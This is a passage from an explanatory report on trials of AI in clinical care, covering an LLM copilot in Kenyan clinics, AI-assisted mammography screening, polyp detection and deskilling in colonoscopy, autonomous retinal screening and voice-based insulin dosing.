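2. The software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer.
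3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer changes the plan or leaves it alone. If the officer changes it, the model checks it again.

In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinical officer diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 and very small red cells. The model flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Weed wanted his problem list to catch this kind of omission.

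The officer still gathers the data and makes every decision. The computer mainly comments on a plan the officer has already written, which resembles the doctor-first order in Everett and colleagues' trial. The computer cannot comment on anything the officer never asked the patient about or didn't write down.

Much of the work went into deciding when to run the check and what should trigger an alert. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda loosened the rule because acting on every alert would have forced officers to change too much about how they recorded histories.

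### What physicians found in the notes

Penda and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the new tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and Korom and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The error rates below cover the main period, from March, and are derived from the published reductions.

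| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance, so the error rates are uncertain. The comparison between visits with and without the tool is less affected, because the physicians did not know which visits involved it, and random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller.

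A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. The model reads the notes and prompts officers to fill gaps in them, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may come from better notes about the same care. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

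The effect depended on how actively Penda encouraged officers to use the tool. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group would have, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

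Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which fell from 45% to 35% of visits. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning rather than losing skills. That may be right, but officers may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

The tool had no clear effect on how patients felt. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

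One patient died in each group, and the model had raised red alerts during both patients' visits. In the comparison group, it had flagged a young adult's chest pain and fast heartbeat, but the officer could not see the alerts. In the AI Consult group, it had recommended oxygen for an infant, but nobody knows whether the officer saw the recommendation. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

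### The trial with patients

A trial designed to measure patients' health began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports the trial, in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned officers rather than patients because officers would remember the tool's advice when treating later patients. The patients did not know which group their officer was in.

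The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure, without knowing which group the officer was in. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means the event was less common with the tool, after adjustment for clinic and officer.

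| | With AI Consult | Without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Better rating for completeness of notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
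| Correct antibiotic use in fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

In the first row, slightly more patients failed treatment with the tool, yet the odds ratio favours it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics. Suppose that 4% of patients at one clinic fail treatment with the tool and 5% without it, and that at another clinic the figures are 1% and 2%. If officers with the tool see 800 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, 34 fail. If officers without it see 200 and 800, only 26 fail, even though the failure rate without the tool is higher at both clinics.

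The trial's groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 and 585 did. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

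Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The language model cost about four US cents per patient. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often as officers without it, but spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in their group (interval 4 to 25 cents), perhaps because they chose cheaper drugs. That saving would more than cover the cost of the model, though not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers had not planned the cost analysis in advance. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

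The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why better notes did not mean fewer failures

Many of the patients would have recovered whatever the officer did, according to Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If he is right, most of the errors that physicians find when they review records should do no visible harm within two weeks. This fits the results: physicians in the 2025 study found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but about 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure. The tool seemed to prevent a diagnostic error in about 55 of every 1,000 visits, while only about 20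 of every 1,000 patients in the trial's control group had a treatment failure to prevent.

So few failures also make a benefit hard to detect. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for advice that officers could ignore. If the tool has a modest benefit, a trial of this size should produce an estimate that shows a benefit but has a wide interval, as this one did. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That figure may be too high for treatment failure. On the trial's planning assumptions, about 45,000 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the adjusted estimate, and Penda has about 400,000 visits a year.

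Treatment failure may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic may leave a patient dissatisfied, and if the patient comes back, the visit could count as a failure. Korom and colleagues ran this comparison after seeing the data, so it is a reason for caution about the measure but only tentative evidence.

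Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. But if the tool had long-term benefits for these patients, officers using it should already have been diagnosing these conditions and starting treatment more often. Instead, they diagnosed slightly fewer new cases of high blood pressure, and 17% of those patients started treatment, compared with 24% in the other group. These differences could be chance, but they give no reason to expect that longer follow-up alone would have changed the result. They also add to the suspicion that the tool improved officers' notes more than patients' care.

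Officers' uneven response to the advice is a better-supported explanation. They followed the red alerts fully in only 20% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, although the panel thought nearly all of the alerts were sound. This resembles a low *a* in the accuracy formula, and Bentegeac and colleagues saw the same failure to accept good advice among kidney specialists. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and in the 2025 study the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the month before Penda's campaign, compared with 13% afterwards. Similarly, clinicians in the 2005 Coupler trial thought the software's information was good but barely changed the care they gave. The Kenyan data cannot show that patients would have done better if officers had complied, because nobody randomly assigned officers to comply.

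The control group may also have given better care than an ordinary control group would. Every officer could use the old button in 2024, and some in the control group had probably used the new version until a few days before the trial. If officers learn from the tool, as Korom and colleagues believe, those officers would have kept some of its benefit during the trial. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, which leaves less to improve than at most clinics.

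GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial was published. OpenAI, which sells the model, wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". The quality of the red alerts supports that claim, but physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's last signal on treatment was green. Even if some of those were only differences of opinion, a stronger model would probably catch more errors, since newer models have far outscored GPT-4 on written treatment decisions. A newer model would help less with the alerts that officers already receive but only partly follow.

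## AI in mammography and colonoscopy

AI Consult could help a patient only if the officer noticed the advice and changed the plan. Software that reads medical images doesn't have to depend on the doctor in this way, because a hospital can decide in advance which images a doctor looks at and which get a second look. Some breast screening programmes now use AI to do this sorting. In colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, the software analyses the video as the doctor watches it and marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

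### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. That is a small gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

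The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could show where a second reader is worth having. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure built around a commercial program called Transpara. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier images in which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determines who reads it:

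| Score | Radiologists | What the software shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of risk | Two, told to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm | The score, a special flag and marks |

The radiologist first reads the image without the marks, then switches them on. She can clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or take the case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reader list.

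Using one reader instead of two for examinations that score 1 to 9 should lead to few additional missed cancers, because few cancers receive those scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening scored 10. Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 60 have a cancer visible on the image, with 53 of those cancers among 1,000 examinations that score 10 and seven among the other 9,000. If the first reader misses one cancer in five, a second reader would have about 11 missed cancers to find in the 1,000 high-scoring examinations and one or two in the other 9,000.

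### The MASAI results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

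| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Nearly all the reduction in reading came from about 49,000 examinations that had one reader instead of two.

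The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the publicity implied. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* described a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's designers set out to show that the AI procedure would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the trial showed this. That is a good result for a procedure that removes almost half the reading, but it doesn't prove that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

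The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, but radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening. Most of those extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they were larger, and finding them early could help. Others might never have caused trouble, and the women who have them receive treatment they did not need. Both kinds count as successes in the last row of the table.

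Hernström and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and low-grade in situ cancers, the early kind least likely to spread, did not increase. However, the slowest-growing grade of invasive cancer increased the most, from 67 cases to 100. The number of large tumours found at the women's next screening would help settle the question.

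Sorting alone cannot explain why radiologists found more cancers, because it only removes readings. The increase must have come from the marks, the scores, or both. The MASAI team deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would look harder at high-scoring images and be slower to recall women with low-scoring ones. This puts a tendency close to automation bias to good use. But the radiologists did not simply follow the scores, and recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction. Because sorting, marks and scores were used together for every woman in the AI group, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

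### Leaving normal images unread

A larger German study, PRAIM, tested a different arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how it followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It gave no alert on the 1.5% it rated most suspicious until a radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious. A "safety net" then showed her the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider.

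This is the doctor-first order from Everett and colleagues' trial, and the radiologist sees the second opinion only when it differs from their own. The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women had breast cancer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women. Much of the difference in detection came from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate number of suspicious images. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely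 to end up in either group, and a series of checks supported the correction. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ, which raises the same concern about unnecessary treatment as in MASAI.

The tag made radiologists faster, with a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 7,700, and recalled 1,905 women to find them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, the reading workload would have fallen by 57%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, and cancer detection would still have been 17% higher.

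OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish trial, AITIC, that applied two strategies to the same examinations of 31,301 women in Córdoba. One was double reading without AI. In the other, Transpara classified every examination scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no radiologist involved, which covered nearly two-thirds of the women, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

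| | Double reading | AI clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but it missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those 24 were among the 19,917 examinations that the software cleared alone, or about one in every 1,800. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. A programme considering this arrangement would have to weigh those 11 cancers against the almost 40,000 readings it would save radiologists, who could use the time for harder images or other patients.

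Recalls rose enough that the AI strategy failed the trial's test on that measure. There were about seven more recalls per 1,000 women for one more cancer found. The extra recalls must have come from the images that radiologists read with AI support, since women the software had cleared could not be recalled. MASAI used the same version of the software and had no such increase in false alarms, so how a programme uses the scores and marks seems to matter a great deal.

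In the Córdoba trial, radiologists also read every woman's images in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the trial could not measure interval cancers for each strategy.

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because they lack staff. A British trial planned for 700,000 women at 30 sites will test software in place of the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

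### Why sorting can beat both readers

In the vignette trials, doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone, because they often could not tell when to trust it. Sorting cases takes that decision away from the individual doctor. Whoever sets the thresholds decides once which cases the software can handle, and can check that choice on thousands of old images with known outcomes.

Suppose a program is right in 85% of 1,000 cases and a doctor in 90%. The program gives high-confidence answers in 600 of the cases, and those are also easier for the doctor.

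| | 600 cases the program is sure about | 400 other cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 594 | 256 | 850 |
| Doctor alone | 576 | 324 | 900 |
| Program takes the 600, doctor takes the rest | 594 | 324 | 918 |

The split does better than the program or the doctor alone, even though the program is worse than the doctor overall, and it leaves the doctor with 600 fewer cases. But this works only if the program is right more often when it is more confident. If it picked its 600 cases at random, it would get 510 right and the doctor would get 360 of the others right, for a total of 870, fewer than the doctor would get alone.

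AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a similar pattern with real images, in a test on stored German mammograms. The software alone found 84.6% of the cancers, and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the software handled the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together found 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either alone.

AI that sorts scans well doesn't help patients if reading the scans isn't what delays or limits their care. The LungIMPACT trial, at five National Health Service trusts in England, used AI to put abnormal chest X-rays at the front of the radiologists' queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital group that led the trial, reported that this did not significantly shorten the time to a diagnosis of lung cancer. The trial didn't change any later step, so a patient whose X-ray was read sooner presumably still waited as long for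 further tests.

Sorting can also direct a scarce test to the people most likely to benefit. In a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI, AI picked out women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk of cancer seemed high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who then had an MRI scan. The AI changed which women got a better test, which the radiologist could not have done by reading the mammograms more carefully.

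### Marking polyps in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, the doctor passes the camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Researchers usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

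Pooled trials show that AI raises this rate and reduces the number of adenomas doctors miss, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review. The extra adenomas are mostly very small, and there is no long-term evidence yet that finding them prevents deaths. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which rarely matter, and each unnecessary removal has a cost and some risk. The examination takes about nine seconds longer with AI.

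Results vary widely between trials. In an Italian trial, the detection rate rose from 40% to 54% with AI. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant gain among experienced doctors, whose rate was 43% without AI and 44% with it. But they found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 27% of patients with AI against 11% without. Studies in routine practice have tended to be less favourable than the early trials.

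One reason may be that this arrangement doesn't divide the work between the doctor and the software. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp behind a fold until the doctor moves the camera. The doctor must still watch throughout, dismiss false detections and spot the polyps the software misses. In mammography, a radiologist's lapse in concentration affects the images she is reading, and sorting can send the most suspicious ones to a second reader. A colonoscopy depends on one doctor's attention throughout, with or without the software, and the software may change how that doctor pays attention.

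### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors' performance without AI changed after they began using it. They followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI for some colonoscopies, and counted only the examinations done without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The counts are compatible with a fall of about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

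The study compared two periods and had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused some of the fall. The patients may have been younger or had different reasons for the examination, or the clinics may have been busier and the doctors more hurried.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used Norwegian data and found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer and in 30% of patients with symptoms. For this difference alone to lower the overall rate by six points, more than a fifth of all patients would have to move from the first group to the second, which would be hard to miss. Several smaller changes together, or a heavier workload, are more plausible alternative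 explanations, and an observational study can't rule them all out.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* treats the Polish result as emerging evidence that relying on AI may weaken doctors' skills. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, urges caution in interpreting it and looks to the large ACCEPT study to show whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths. A cleaner test of deskilling would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then compare the two groups without it.

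### What happened when Norwegian doctors lost the AI

Pedersen and colleagues did part of this. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
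| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher. The fall in Poland corresponds to odds about 27% lower. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely.

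Both results could be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured examinations without AI during a period when the same doctors were using it for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues measured them after AI had been permanently withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI, which suggests that they searched less actively. A doctor who relies on AI to mark polyps may also search less when it is unavailable, without having forgotten how to find them. Such a lapse of attention can recover faster than a lost skill.

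The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the improvement that less experienced doctors make with practice could hide a loss of skill. Three of the doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Neither study covers doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the first day, so whether such doctors develop the skill at all remains an open question.

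### When a lost skill matters

Weed wanted knowledge kept in tools, and would have asked why doctors needed to be able to find polyps themselves. Finding polyps depends partly on handling the camera, and Weed did want people to prove they could do such hands-on tasks well. But if software reliably recognises polyps on the screen, his argument applies to that part of the work. On this view, doctors losing the ability to recognise polyps matters only if the software may be unavailable or wrong.

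A missing tool does most damage when the same doctors work both with and without it, as they did at the Polish centres. If the fall of six points in examinations without AI is taken at face value, and AI raises detection by 14 points when it is on, as in the Italian trial, a clinic would find more overall than before it adopted AI only if it used AI in more than about 30% of examinations. With the gain of 7.6 points among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the threshold is about 44%. With no gain, as among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the clinic would never find more. These figures combine different countries and slightly different measures, so they are only illustrative.

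A clinic that uses AI in every examination would avoid the loss, except when the equipment fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it. In a clinic that uses AI for half its examinations, the patients examined without it are worse off than if the clinic had never bought it, and an average across all patients hides this.

A tool that makes errors is a harder problem because the errors can go unnoticed. Pedersen and colleagues note that their software may not have learned to recognise the abnormal tissue of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. For those patients the main safeguard is the doctor's own ability to spot it, which deskilling would weaken. Weed's answer was to record outcomes and correct the software. Breast screening programmes are fairly well placed to do this, because they can match their records against a cancer registry and count interval cancers within about two years.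 In Córdoba, researchers knew of the 11 cancers the software had wrongly cleared only because radiologists were still reading every image. Once radiologists stop doing so, a missed cancer will be found only when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

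## Systems that diagnose or treat without a clinician

In Córdoba, radiologists still read every mammogram that the software had cleared. A few systems work without a clinician's check, or are meant to eventually. Each takes over a single task, such as looking for diabetic eye disease, adjusting an insulin dose or renewing a prescription.

### Reading the retina in a primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can prevent most of the resulting blindness if they find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, early enough. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to the clinic where patients already go for their diabetes. A staff member photographs each eye twice. Within seconds the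 software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the pictures are too poor to tell.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. If the software rejected their pictures three times, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again, which about a quarter of patients needed. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and expert readers graded those without knowing the software's answers. For 819 patients, both the software and the experts gave a usable answer:

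| Experts' grading | Software reported disease | Software reported none |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The software therefore found 87% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90% of those without it (its specificity). The specificity rises to 91% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited to get enough cases. Of the patients recruited in the ordinary way, 19% had more than mild retinopathy. In 1,000 such patients, software this accurate would refer about 169 people who have the disease and 75 who do not, and would miss 25. Most of those 25 would probably have milder disease, since the software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. They should also have another examination a year later.

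A nearly identical version of the software had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. The drop probably came partly from beginners taking the pictures and partly from a stricter comparison, because the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina. Still, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who looked directly into the eye found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. IDx, the company that made the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software and the results locked until the trial ended.

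In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first medical AI the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The authorisation covers one disease, and an eye specialist might notice others. In the trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It also missed 13 of the 26 patients with deposits or other changes that can precede loss of central vision. It was not designed to find these conditions, but a patient told that the eye test was clear may not know that.

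### Liability and uptake

A family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph has no way to check the software's answer, so blaming her for a wrong answer would be hard to justify. IDx-DR's maker deals with this by accepting liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 paper, calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It puts the cost of errors on the party that can correct the software, but presumably would not cover a clinic that never told the patient about a referral.

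The maker also reports that over 1,000 clinics have installed the system, but that figure does not show how many people had an eye examination they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial called ACCESS, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises. Autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. This is plausible, since patients are unlikely to miss an examination that takes place during a visit they are already making. But completion is a process measure, and screening protects sight only if people who test positive then see a specialist and get treatment.

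The FDA cleared another company's similar system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker of IDx-DR has tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera that needs one picture per eye. As with mammograms that no radiologist reads, nobody routinely supplies corrections to these systems. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out this weakness.

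### Adjusting insulin by fixed rules

Many people with type 2 diabetes take a once-daily injection of long-acting insulin. The right dose varies from person to person, so someone has to start low and raise it in steps. In ordinary care this happens at clinic visits three to six months apart, and many patients stay on too little for years.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, gave 16 patients at Stanford's clinics an Amazon smart speaker that adjusted their basal insulin dose at home. A clinician first chose the starting dose, the target range for blood sugar before breakfast and the instructions for changing the dose. Each day, in a conversation of about two minutes, patients told the speaker how much insulin they had taken and what their blood sugar was, and it told them what dose to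 take next.

The AI in the trial handled the conversation, while fixed rules that followed published guidelines set the dose. A hypothetical protocol might start a patient on 10 units, add two units every three days while her average reading stays above 130, and cut the dose by a fifth after any reading below 70. If she needs 24 units, she would reach that dose after seven increases, in three weeks. A doctor who sees her every three months and adds four units each time would need four visits, or about a year. The gain comes almost entirely from adjusting the dose more often, so a patient with a printed copy of the rules might in principle do as well.

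Clinicians managed insulin as usual for another 16 patients, who used a speaker that only reminded them to keep a log. Both groups took part for eight weeks.

| | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients with blood sugar under control at eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
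| Change in morning blood sugar (mg/dL) | −46 | +23 |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Fewer than half of the usual-care group reached the right dose before the trial ended, so their median time is only a lower limit. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance even with 32 people, but its true size is uncertain. Blood sugar got worse in the usual-care group, which makes the software look better by comparison, and patients reported most of the data themselves. Nayak and colleagues screened 330 people to find these 32, all of whom spoke English and could manage the routine at home.

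The main danger of insulin is blood sugar low enough to cause collapse. The software lowered the dose after each of the 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar in its group, and nobody in either group had a severe one. But with none among 16 people, the risk of a severe episode could still be as high as one in six over eight weeks, so only a much larger trial could show that the software is safe.

The trial comes close to Ashby's amplifier, except that the clinician approved the dosing rules as well as the goal, could follow the readings online, and changed the protocol for four of the 16 patients. Supporters of autonomous AI now cite the result, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), although the trial provides little evidence about software that works out its own doses. One program for people with type 1 diabetes did adapt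 its advice to the patient, but it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that patients also accepted the program's mealtime recommendations less often than the calculator's (79% against 94%).

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

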